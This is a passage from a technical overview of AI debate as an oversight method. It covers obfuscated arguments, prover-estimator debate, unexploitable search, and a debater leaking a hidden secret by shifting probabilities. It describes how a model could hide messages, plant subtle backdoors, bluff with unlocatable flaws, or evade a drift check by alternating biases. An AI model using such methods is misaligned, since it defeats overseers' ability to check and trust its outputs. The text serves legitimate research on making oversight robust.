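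Barnes and Christiano ran into the same difficulty with claims that depend on each other. An honest debater might know that *A* and *B* can't both be true without knowing which is false. Giving each a probability of 50% suggests a 25% chance that both are true. Under their rules, later answers take earlier ones as given, so the honest debater can say that *A* has a 50% chance of being true and that *B* has no chance of being true if *A* is. The judge then has to read *B* together with everything it depends on.

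Probabilities also require a different scoring rule. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the overconfident debater wins 98% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano therefore reward debaters with a scoring rule that gives the best average score for stating one's real probability. With a logarithmic rule, the overconfident debater scores about 0.02 more than an honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 less when it is false, so the honest debater scores 0.086 more on average. However, the training signal is noisier, because overconfidence still scores higher 49 times out of 50 and the model learns to avoid it only from rare large losses.

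To check even a simple average over a million records, the debaters have to halve the data about 20 times. Irving and colleagues point out that the debaters also need a way to describe each part in terms the judge understands.

### Concepts the judge can't formalize

Judges can sometimes check reasoning about concepts they don't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, where the debate comes down to whether a certain "free functor" is unique. Both debaters accept that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that the conclusion follows.

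This works because one can handle the terms mechanically, which isn't true of much expert knowledge. Barnes and colleagues considered a question about the strange behaviour of slinky toys. Videos showed clearly what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. The experimenters decided to avoid such questions because they didn't expect debate to work when a debater's only argument is that people have seen the effect happen. They also looked for questions with one clearly right answer, so the puzzles they kept are among the more favourable cases for debate.

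Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument that a layperson could check at every step. A radiologist may recognise a disease on a scan because the scan resembles hundreds of earlier cases, without having an argument for the diagnosis from simpler principles.

One could test the radiologist on a hundred scans with known diagnoses. The judge could then rely on the radiologist's track record without understanding the concept. This requires known cases similar enough to the disputed one. A track record is also less convincing for an AI model than for a radiologist, because a model that recognised the test could do well on it and mislead the judge afterwards.

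### When nobody can tell

Some questions are too hard for the debaters or would take too long to debate, so the right answer is "I can't tell." Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can defend the admission against an opponent. Otherwise, a debater could win any debate by pleading ignorance.

Suppose the question is who wins a game from a certain position, and the debate allows a hundred moves. Alice claims that the game is too long to settle within the limit. They play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins in time, he has shown that a debate could answer the question. If both play perfectly and Bob doesn't win in time, Alice was right.

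It isn't enough for a game to contain long lines of play, because those lines may not matter. In a smaller example, Max wants a high final score and Min wants a low one. The debate is about whether the score with best play is at most 4, and it allows only two moves:

- In one game, Min can steer to a final score of 4 or 2 within two moves. This proves the claim, although other lines go on for longer.
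- In another, Max has an opening that leaves Min two choices. Min can end the game at 10, which is too high, or move to a position from which Max still has to play. So two moves can't establish the claim, and Max has justified ignorance. The true value is 5, so a longer debate would show the claim to be false.

Ignorance can be defined exactly in these games because their rules and the debate's limit are exact. The definition is less clear when the question is where to go on vacation. Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob then has to name an advantage of Bali that Alaska doesn't offset, and the judge has to decide which advantages are comparable.

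Developers can see whether debaters claim not to know the answer so often that debate becomes useless. The opposite failure, in which Alice confidently answers a question that nobody can answer and Bob cannot win by pointing this out, is harder to detect.

### Random processes

When the question is a forecast, the debaters may know the odds of every outcome, but it is hard to stop one of them from presenting an unlikely outcome as typical. The halving argument checks a long simulation by finding a single false step. If each step involves chance, Alice can choose chance events that lead to the unlikely outcome without making any step false.

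Suppose a simulation covers a hundred months, each equally likely to be good or bad for sales. Alice describes a run with 80 good months. No single month is suspicious, but the chance of 80 or more good months is below one in a billion.

Here, Bob could win by counting the good months. Irving and colleagues doubt that such a revealing statistic always exists. In a weather simulation, a few ordinary gusts might determine where a storm goes two weeks later. Alice could choose the gusts that suit her without making any statistic look odd. Bob could present another plausible run in which the storm goes elsewhere, but a dishonest Bob could do the same when Alice's run is typical.

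The 2018 theorem still applies if the question includes all the random numbers used in the simulation, because the simulation then has only one correct result. But the debaters must work out exactly what those numbers lead to, which Irving and colleagues think practical models probably couldn't learn to do, especially for chaotic systems.

They left the problem open. Doubly-efficient debate solves part of it by making the random draws joint, so Alice can no longer choose the gusts. But the debaters then have to go through the simulation step by step, so they can't handle the exponentially long simulations that halving allowed.

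### Many acceptable answers

Most requests to an AI model have many good answers. A thousand different programs may pass the same tests, and a judge who would accept any of them cannot control which one the model picks.

*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) describes how a misaligned model could use this freedom. It might choose correct code that makes a later attack easier, or hide messages in its choices. As a research adviser, it might give sound advice while systematically leaving out whatever the researchers have overlooked. One commenter objected that this last case is ordinary underperformance, because people would prefer the more complete advice if they saw both versions. Subtle security flaws are a clearer example, since the code may do well on everything anyone can check.

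Their remedy is to make the model choose at random among good answers, through a game:

1. Bob sees the task and secretly marks some possible answers as "evil".
2. Alice gives an answer without knowing which ones he marked.
3. If her answer is unmarked, she wins.
4. If it is marked, Bob wins only if he can produce an unmarked answer that scores about as well.

Suppose there are eight equally good programs. If Alice always gives the same one, Bob marks it, leaves another unmarked, and wins every time. If she picks at random, she wins at least one time in eight whatever he does, because he loses if he marks all eight and has no alternative to offer. Bob's best strategy is to leave one random program unmarked, which limits her to winning one time in eight. So with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice picks uniformly at random, and a secret goal can't influence her choice.

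Random choice is safe only if enough of the good-looking answers are harmless. Pfau and Irving assume that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar score, and conclude that at least half of Alice's answers will be good. That conclusion needs the slightly stronger assumption that different bad answers have different good neighbours. If seven of the eight programs are versions of the eighth with a backdoor added, every bad program has a good neighbour, but Alice will deliver a backdoored program seven times out of eight.

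One bad answer in two would be terrible if a single backdoor can cause a disaster, but it may be tolerable if harm requires coordination. If an attack needs the same kind of flaw in 20 separate programs, and each has it independently with probability one half, the chance that all 20 have it is about one in a million. A reply in the comments similarly suggests that the game can more realistically stop a model from pursuing the same side goal across many tasks, and concedes that making the total probability of harm low would take a very strong assumption.

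Real tasks have too many possible answers for Alice to learn to choose uniformly among them, and a model could appear random by varying only the variable names in its answers. Pfau and Irving therefore suggest that Bob mark answers with a short prompt, which would pick out meaningful differences and ignore trivial ones. Safety then depends on short prompts being able to describe every kind of harmful answer.

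A commenter objected that Bob can reverse any such prompt. If he can mark insecure code, he can also mark secure code, and a model that would always have written secure code now has an incentive not to. The defence was that most prompts have nothing to do with safety, so Bob would rarely gain by doing this, but nobody has shown this. The commenter preferred to penalise a model for departing from what a careful human would have written, but this requires human examples and may limit the model to human ability.

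### Honest arguments with a hidden purpose

Debaters also choose which arguments to make. In an example from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a model correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that points to neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict and also forms a belief about the cause, which nobody had asked about.

The paper gives the model a task score Φ, which is 1 if it wins the debate and 0 if it loses, and a hidden score Ψ. The model chooses the strategy that maximises Φ + λΨ among those whose expected task score is at least γ, where λ is the weight it puts on its hidden aim. In the case studied, that aim is to reveal a secret *Q*, which is +1 or −1. Ψ measures how many bits of information about *Q* the judge's view of the debate contains.

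The debate is the stochastic version of doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice states a probability for each step. She adds a small amount Δ to every probability if *Q* is +1 and subtracts it if *Q* is −1. A reader of the whole transcript can then guess *Q* from a slight excess of ones or zeros.

Bob doesn't object if Δ is small enough. *K* limits how strongly the answer depends on the oracle's probabilities, which keeps small errors from changing the verdict but also gives Alice room to signal. Let *d* be 150*K*, rounded up. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*) and the debaters estimate probabilities carefully enough, Alice wins with a probability within 1.5 percentage points of *M*'s own probability of outputting "yes". Provided that no step is nearly certain either way, the information about *Q* grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until it reaches a constant fraction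 of all there is to know.

For *K* = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that limit, Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after 5.8 million steps and is below 0.002 after 10,000. (The paper's discussion section uses Δ*T* instead of Δ²*T*, which would make the leak look 2,400 times larger.) The analysis also assumes that the judge sees the whole transcript, whereas the judge in doubly-efficient debate can read a single disputed step. Auditors who read complete records would be the people most exposed to this signal, and other models could read those records too.

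These numbers seem to understate how worrying the bridge example is, because a debater who chooses which true facts to mention has far more freedom than one who shifts probabilities by 0.04 points, and the theorem doesn't limit that freedom. But the measure counts all information about *Q*, including information people would be glad to have. An engineer, for example, might well want to know why the bridge decayed.

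In the paper's partial remedy, Bob can also object to a persistent drift over the last *W* steps. An honest Alice still wins with probability at least 3/5 when her claim is true, while an Alice who biases every step by at least 1/(*d*√*W*) wins with probability at most 1/150. The window has to be longer than 256 steps for this guarantee to cover any bias below 1/(16*d*), and the judge has to estimate the probability at every step in the window instead of at one.

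The check also measures only the average deviation. Alice could evade it by raising the probabilities at odd steps and lowering them at even steps when *Q* is +1, and doing the reverse when *Q* is −1. The deviations would cancel, and a reader who knew the pattern could still recover *Q*.

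## Honest debaters with limited computing power

Bob wins the prime-counting debate because he knows the true count in every range. A debater with unlimited computing power always knows such facts, so the 2018 theorem doesn't cover a debater who is sure that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Trained models may often be in that position.

Doubly-efficient debate works for honest debaters with limited computing power, but only because Alice writes out every step. The problem returns when she splits her claim into subclaims and leaves most of the steps unwritten, as debaters do in recursive debate.

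### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in the physics debates between people at OpenAI. After recursion and cross-examination had dealt with evasive and ambiguous debaters, dishonest debaters found they could win with long arguments in which nearly every step was true and neither debater knew which step was false. Barnes and Christiano call these *obfuscated arguments*.

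As far as they could tell, one could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, including those about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They had no remedy, and saw no easy alternative to reading every step to find the mistake. At the early branches, it was unclear even which half of the argument contained it.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best reply in a debate might be too hard to compute. In the 2020 debates, people arguing in ordinary language could often create such situations with arguments that looked honest.

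The recipe is simple in formal logic. Suppose that Alice has to defend the false claim that a bridge design is safe. She picks a related statement that both debaters consider equally likely to be true or false, such as that the steel meets a certain standard. She then makes two claims:

- **Claim 1:** The steel meets the standard.
- **Claim 2:** If the steel meets the standard, the design is safe.

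In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Since the design is unsafe, exactly one of Alice's claims is false: claim 2 if the steel meets the standard, and claim 1 if it doesn't. Bob knows that the design is unsafe but not whether the steel meets the standard, so he can only guess which claim to dispute.

Alice can defend each claim in the same way. For claim 1, she picks another uncertain statement, such as that the supplier passed its last inspection. For claim 2, she picks a third, such as that the designer has built similar bridges. This gives four claims:

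- **Claim 1.1:** If the supplier passed, claim 1 is true.
- **Claim 1.2:** If claim 1.1 is true, claim 1 is true.
- **Claim 2.1:** If the designer has built similar bridges, claim 2 is true.
- **Claim 2.2:** If claim 2.1 is true, claim 2 is true.

Again, exactly one of them is false:

| Does the steel meet the standard? | What else matters | The false claim |
|---|---|---|
| No | The supplier passed | 1.1 |
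| No | The supplier failed | 1.2 |
| Yes | The designer has built similar bridges | 2.1 |
| Yes | The designer hasn't | 2.2 |

If the three statements are independent, each of the four claims has a 1/4 chance of being false. After ten rounds, one of 1,024 claims is false, and Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it by guessing. In a real debate, Alice would choose subclaims that sound like an honest debater's.

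This works only if Bob can't find out whether Alice's statements are true. If he can look up the steel's test certificate, he knows at once whether to dispute claim 1 or claim 2.

### Finding a factor

In one well-known case, Bob can't look anything up. A computer can quickly tell that a large number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. For example, if *x* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*x*−1) by *x* leaves a remainder of 1. For *x* = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this test to detect composite numbers that it misses, and is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

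Nobody knows a similarly fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors when *x* is the product of two large random primes. The security of RSA encryption depends on this.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* turns this difference into a debate. Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into *q* intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob picks an interval, Alice divides it into *q* smaller ones, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge then divides *x* by that number.

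For *x* = 91 and *q* = 3, the intervals are 2–31, 32–61 and 62–90. Bob picks the first, then 2–11, then 6–8, then 7, and wins. He can do this because he already knows that 7 is a factor.

Barnes and Christiano's example was RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that Alice is wrong. But at most two of her intervals contain a factor, and Bob doesn't know which. If he had an efficient method for always picking an interval that contains one, he could use it to find a factor after about 2,000 halvings. So Bob can win this debate reliably only if he can factor *x*.

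### What the judge sees

Bob can still make his own argument by presenting the result of the primality test, together with a proof that the test is reliable. But Alice can reply that his proof contains a mistake she can't locate, just as Bob has to say that her intervals contain a mistake he can't locate.

The judge therefore sees two long arguments. For each, one debater says it is sound and the other says it has a flaw they can't locate. Any step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be correct, and a step checked in Alice's almost certainly will be too. If one of Alice's thousand steps is false, the judge would have to check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

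Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. Bob might convince the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of *x*. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for his proof, while his failure to find a factor would be no evidence for her claim.

Barnes and Christiano found no such clear difference in the physics debates, because honest arguments could also be long and depend on every step. Two honest arguments they drew up had about 30 claims each when less than half filled in. The debaters' probabilities also differed little at the lowest level, where the largest gap was roughly 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they considered probably unreasonable.

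One commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. A researcher on the project agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's reasons might be hard to defend. For example, an expert who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't. This feeling may well be right, but a judge who hasn't solved those problems can't check it. Similarly, even if an honest debater really would have noticed any flaw, the judge needs a reason to believe that.

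After these results, Barnes and Christiano expected much less from debate. They had used cross-examination to extend the 2018 theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a class at least as large that allows exponentially long arguments. They now think that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, one can trust only conclusions in MA (Merlin–Arthur). In this class, Merlin sends a single proof, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random choices. Debate may still let people verify arguments too long for them to read, but the arguments have to be short compared with the computation used in training.

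### Steps for models and steps for people

A model may reach a conclusion in far fewer steps than it would take to justify the conclusion to a person. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent this with two oracles. *H* is human judgement, as before, and *D* is what the debaters can work out with their learned shortcuts. Each oracle can answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". Whenever *H* answers "yes" or "no", *D* gives the same answer, and *D* also answers some questions for which *H* returns "don't know".

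The model assumes that people could in principle check anything *D* knows. For each query to *D*, a longer computation that uses only *H* gives the same answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a standard computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, so the human version should be at most polynomially longer. That can still be far too long for people to carry out. If the human version takes *n*³ steps where the AI takes *n*, a million steps for the AI become 10¹⁸ for people, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention exponents as high as 100.

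Recursion could avoid most of this work. Suppose a model needs 1,000 steps to reach an answer, and each step would take 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person, so a full justification has a million steps. In a two-level debate, Alice writes the model's 1,000 steps and Bob disputes one. She then writes the 1,000 smaller steps that justify it, Bob disputes one of those, and a rater judges it. Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. With four such levels, she would write 4,000 instead of 10¹².

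This saving disappears if Alice can rely on steps that *D* can't settle. Suppose the right response to all 1,000 model steps is "don't know", but Alice writes "yes" or "no" for each anyway, and exactly one of her answers is wrong. Bob can't tell which, so he has to go through the human version of every step, which brings the total back to a million. If he instead picks one step at random, he catches her one time in a thousand.

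The two-oracle model also probably understates how hard it is to explain an AI model's knowledge to people. In principle, a person could check every multiplication inside a neural network and so prove that it outputs "yes", but that wouldn't give anyone a reason to think "yes" is right. An overseer needs a justification in terms that people accept, and the Church–Turing thesis doesn't guarantee that the network can find one.

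Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from patterns in data. Debate is meant for the first kind. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a model that learns to translate from separate texts in each language, without any translated examples. Its evidence for choosing a particular word may be spread over a huge number of sentences, none of which proves much by itself. Like the radiologist, the model may be right without having an argument that a judge could follow. For such knowledge, Barnes and Christiano were considering ways to make what a model learns from data trustworthy in general, so that it wouldn't have to justify each answer in a debate.

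### Challenges with a planted answer

Alice's obfuscated argument depends on her claiming to know things she doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered letting Bob expose this by asking her a similar question whose answer he already knows.

In the primality example, Bob picks two large primes and multiplies them. He then shows the product to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims that none of the intervals contains a factor, Bob can point to one that does without being able to factor the product, because he chose the primes.

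Under the proposed rules, Bob can continue the debate on his planted question if the copy claims to know the answer. If the copy says "I don't know", he must dispute a step in Alice's original argument instead. This works in general only if Bob can produce questions with planted answers that Alice can't distinguish from the questions that normally come up. If she can tell them apart, she can admit ignorance about the planted questions and keep bluffing about the rest.

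Planting an answer can be infeasible. A cryptographic hash function scrambles an input into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows an efficient way to reverse it. Suppose the question gives a string *x* and asks for a string *w* such that hashing the two together produces only zeros. To plant an answer, Bob needs a pair that produces zeros, and finding one is hard. If each question instead specifies its own target output, planting is easy, because Bob can hash any *x* and *w* and use the result as the target.

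Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to avoid this difficulty by assuming that each kind of question comes up nearly as often as its opposite. Bob could then take any proposed solution and ask whichever version of the question it solves. But the opposite of an easy question can be very hard. A computer can quickly decide whether a network has a route of at most a given length between two points. Deciding whether it has a longer route that never visits the same point twice is NP-hard, and no known algorithm can do it efficiently. The assumption would therefore require models to answer questions like this one.

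A commenter asked why the copy wouldn't say "I don't know" to every challenge. The authors replied that one would need to show that the planted questions are about as hard as the original ones, so that repeated "I don't know" answers to them count as evidence against Alice. They didn't know how to formalise this usefully, or how to make the protocol work.

The same difficulty would arise with ordinary research. Bob could insert an error into a sound paper and ask a copy of Alice whether the paper is correct. If the copy missed the error, that would cast doubt on Alice's claim to have checked similar papers. But if the copy found it, that might mean only that inserted errors are easier to find than accidental ones.

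### Writing everything out or leaving steps out

Without a remedy for obfuscation, a developer has to choose between two unattractive kinds of debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates the choice with a model that writes a large software change.

Suppose that in a recursive debate, a reviewing model claims that a function gives the wrong result. The coding model traces through the function and cites a library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system uses a different version of the library. The judge only has to check the version number. This is very efficient, but the reviewer has to know where the bug is. If the code fails in a way neither model can locate, the reviewer can't identify a specific error for the judge to check.

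Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by requiring the coding model to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. The coding model has to write all of this documentation even though the judge still reads very little.

A commenter on the 2020 post made a similar proposal, in which both debaters write out their whole argument in terms the judge understands and then quote from each other's text. A researcher on the project replied that this would work and was close to how they expected to run debate in practice. But the method covers only arguments that the debaters have time to write down.

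Recursion is safer when a false conclusion requires many false subclaims. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers in an area support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the claim is false. If Alice says that 50 papers support it, she may be wrong about only one, and Bob has to check all 50 to be sure of finding the error. If she says that 66 support it, she must be wrong about at least 17. Ten random checks would find an error about 96% of the time, compared with 20% in the first case.

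So Bob doesn't need to know where the errors are if there are enough of them. Prover–estimator debate uses probability estimates to exploit this, though as a result it rejects some correct but fragile arguments. Li and colleagues prove that if a claim has only fragile arguments, no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can avoid the extra work.

### How common obfuscation might be

Factoring is an unusual problem, and obfuscation may be much rarer elsewhere. In the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one reader noted that an obfuscated argument must spread the chance of error over many steps so that no step stands out. This is easy with factors but may be difficult for many questions, and the difficulty may be recognisable. The same reader doubted that a debater could lie about a translation for long without contradicting itself.

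In reply, the authors distinguished weak obfuscation from the strong kind in the factoring example. In a weak case, Alice is asked for the best design and may offer the best one she has found, knowing that more work would probably turn up a better one. With more computing time, Bob can often win such a debate by finding a better design. In factoring, the gap between having nothing and having a factor is very wide, so moderate extra time doesn't help. Ruling out strong obfuscation would require showing that such gaps occur only in problems with some additional structure that a protocol can exploit. The authors didn't claim to have shown this.

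The main evidence that obfuscation is common comes from the 2020 debates, in which researchers found obfuscated arguments for every question they studied, none of them about cryptography. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* cites these debates as a sign that obfuscation is "a likely attractor state in some settings", meaning that debaters may drift towards it without anyone intending it.

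But the evidence is limited. All the questions were about physics, and according to Barnes and colleagues, the project relied mostly on tests within the team. The researchers hadn't systematically shown the obfuscated arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. The honest debaters may also have chosen fragile arguments when sturdier ones, with several independent lines of evidence, were available. On the other hand, a researcher on the project suggested that people may not be naturally good at obfuscation and that models could be better at it.

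Recent training experiments provide little evidence about how common obfuscation is. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* and *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (2026) both describe debates about competition mathematics in which one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and a language model judges the exchange. The debaters don't split claims into subclaims and follow only one of them, so they can't hide a flaw in an unwritten part of the argument. The second project also limited each turn to 768 tokens, or several hundred words.

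The second project did observe a closely related failure. The critic learned to attack every solution in strong language, saying for example that it "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof", and a weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has to object in much the same way, because it knows there is a flaw but can't say where. As with accusations of manipulation, the judge can't safely believe all such objections or ignore them all.

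Even if obfuscated arguments are rare among natural arguments, Alice can choose to make one. If only one in a thousand ways of splitting up a false claim hides the flaw, training that rewards her for winning will favour that one. To rely on recursive debate, a developer would need evidence that debaters can't produce obfuscated arguments on purpose for the questions that matter, or that the protocol stops such arguments from winning. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of its requirements.

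## Prover-estimator debate and the arguments it can accept

In ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to pick out the false subclaim, which he can't do if he doesn't know where the flaw is. Prover–estimator debate gives that choice to Alice. Bob only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice then has to find an estimate that is wrong. If neither of them can locate the flaw, the problem is now Alice's, because she can't say which estimate is wrong.

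*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* first appeared in 2025 with an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun, who later joined as co-authors, found and fixed the error. The account below follows the corrected version of July 2026. Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains the idea with less mathematics, but it predates the correction and uses the old conditions that an argument must meet for the protocol to accept it.

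### Round by round

Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*. A number ρ (rho) controls how quickly the stakes rise.

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". A trusted random source draws an answer with Bob's probability. Alice gets a small reward if it matches hers.
2. Alice splits the claim into *q* subclaims. A fixed rule determines whether the claim is true, given which subclaims are true.
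3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. He does this jointly, so he also says how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The random source draws a combination of true and false subclaims from Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into a verdict on the claim. If Alice has said that Bob's earlier probability for the claim was too low, she gains when the verdict comes out higher and loses when it comes out lower. If she has said "too high", the reverse applies, and if she has said "about right", she gets nothing.
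5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with stakes ρ times as high.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, a human judges it. Alice's last and largest reward depends on how far Bob's probability was from the human's answer, and on whether she predicted the direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In every round except the last, the comparison is between two of Bob's own statements, so the human only has to settle one simple claim.

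Suppose the question is whether most of twelve trials found that caffeine helps students learn, and eight of them did. The question is split once, into the twelve trials, and ρ is 4. The stakes are 1/16 for the opening answer, 1/4 for the comparison between the claim and the trials, and 1 for the human's judgement. Alice truthfully says "yes". If Bob is honest, he says 100%, Alice gets 1/16 (0.0625), and neither gains anything afterwards.

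Now suppose that Bob says 20%. Alice's expected opening reward falls to 0.0125, which saves Bob 0.05. Alice says that 20% is too low, and Bob has to assign probabilities to the trials:

- **He tells the truth about the trials.** Every draw then has eight favourable trials, so the verdict is always "yes", and Alice gains 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.2.
- **He stays consistent with his 20%.** Two of the eight favourable trials must then fail together in 80% of draws. If he spreads these failures evenly, each trial fails 20% of the time. Alice gains nothing on average in this round. She then picks one of the eight and says that 80% is too low. The human confirms that the trial was favourable, and she gains 1 × 0.2 = 0.2.

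Either way, Bob loses 0.2 to avoid losing 0.05. Mixing the two doesn't help him. Spreading his error over the trials can shrink it by a factor of four, but the stakes rise by the same factor, so he does best by telling the truth from the start.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

More surprisingly, a dishonest Alice may have hidden a flaw from herself as well as from Bob. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which.

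Bob knows that the claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%. He says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, but they are never all true, so these probabilities are consistent with the 0% he gave the claim.

Alice has to pick a subclaim and say how Bob is wrong. If she says 90% is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time, but one time in ten she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says "too high". If she hides the flaw again by splitting the chosen subclaim into ten, Bob can say 99% for each and will nearly always be off by only one percentage point.

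Bob's probabilities have to be joint for this to work. If he had given each subclaim an independent 90% probability, all ten would be true in 35% of draws, and Alice could win by pointing out that he had given the claim 0%.

Real arguments are less symmetrical, and Alice may have hunches about which parts are weak. The general proof therefore requires Bob's probabilities to be *indistinguishable* from the truth to Alice. This means that, on average over questions, no test built from her strategy should do noticeably better on the right answers than on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities.

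To show that such a Bob exists, the proof starts with an estimator who considers every combination of true and false subclaims equally likely. Whenever a test built from Alice's strategy reveals a difference between his probabilities and the truth, the proof adjusts the probabilities to reduce the difference. This has to stop after a number of adjustments proportional to 2^*q*/δ², where δ is the smallest advantage that counts. The final Bob accounts for everything Alice could use against him, but he may still not know which subclaim is false.

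A developer couldn't carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the right answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but not that training would find him.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers questions for which there is a complete argument for "yes" or "no" that people could check step by step if they had enough time. The debate follows only one path through this argument, so Alice never writes it all out. If each split produces *q* subclaims and there are *d* levels of splitting, the argument can have up to *q*^*d* elementary steps. With ten subclaims per split and five levels, Alice writes 50 subclaims, while the full argument can have 100,000 elementary steps.

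Two conditions apply when Alice is honest. The first, *provability*, requires that a single strategy she can carry out correctly answers every subclaim that could come up. The second, *stability*, requires that small errors in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims do not cause a large error in the probability of the claim. More precisely, if each subclaim's probability is wrong by at most ε, the claim's must be wrong by at most ρε.

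**Completeness.** If each condition holds for all but a fraction γ of questions, then Alice has an honest strategy whose expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on all but a fraction 2γ of questions, however much computing power Bob has.

**Soundness.** For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can keep her average reward at or below *P*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *P* is the fraction of questions she answers correctly. The margin η can be arbitrarily small, but a smaller margin may require a larger Bob.

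Soundness needs neither stability nor provability. If Alice makes a delicate argument full of subclaims that nobody can answer, she still can't earn more than the bound. This is why Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as "required for usefulness, but not for safety".

For ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of about 1/4,096 per question. If she answers only 90% of questions correctly, a good Bob limits her to about 90% of that. Because the honest reward is known in advance, developers can compare it with what Alice receives. If she receives clearly less against a good Bob, either she is often wrong or she hasn't found stable arguments she can defend.

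The theorem also has a version about *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other gives the best reply to it. Here Alice has to commit first because the proof constructs Bob from her strategy. Going first doesn't put her at a disadvantage, since her honest strategy works against every Bob.

If Alice were honest, she would get nearly all of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), and each percentage point of wrong answers reduces her payoff by about 1% of that. So she can't be wrong very often at equilibrium, where both players are within a small tolerance of their best play. By the theorem, for any tolerance τ, if neither player could gain as much as τ/ρ^(*d*+1) by changing strategy, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5τ of questions correctly. With τ at 1%, that is more than 95% of questions.

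But the tolerance is strict. In the example with ρ = 4 and five levels, it is 1% of 1/4,096, or about 2.4 millionths, while the payoff from the last round alone can be as high as 1. The equilibrium theorem also requires that stability and provability each fail on at most about 2.4 questions in a million.

### A chain of steps and a majority of studies

How much the protocol can do depends on ρ. For simple arguments, one can work out ρ from how much damage Bob can do with small errors.

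Suppose a claim depends on a chain of ten steps, all of them true and necessary. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true, so he is wrong by one percentage point on each. If he arranges for no two steps to fail together, some step fails in 10% of draws, and the claim fails with it. His error grows from 1% to 10%, so ρ is 10. For a chain of *q* steps, ρ is *q*.

Eight of the twelve trials are favourable, so the claim that most are favourable fails only if at least two of the eight fail together. With an error of one percentage point on each, Bob has eight points to distribute, and each percentage point of failure in the claim uses at least two of them. The claim therefore fails in at most 4% of draws, and ρ is 4. The same holds for any larger set of studies in which two thirds are favourable, because a quarter of the favourable ones must fail together to remove the majority.

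| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Ten true steps, all necessary | 1 of 10 | 10 |
| Majority of 99 papers, 50 in favour | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| Majority of 99 papers, 66 in favour | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |
| Majority of 12 trials, 8 in favour | 2 of 8 | 4 |
| Three true lines of evidence, any two sufficient | 2 of 3 | 1.5 |

The rows with 99 papers are the two versions of Li and colleagues' example. A narrow majority is even more fragile than the ten-step chain. Researchers check for the same weakness in a meta-analysis by repeating it with one study left out and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

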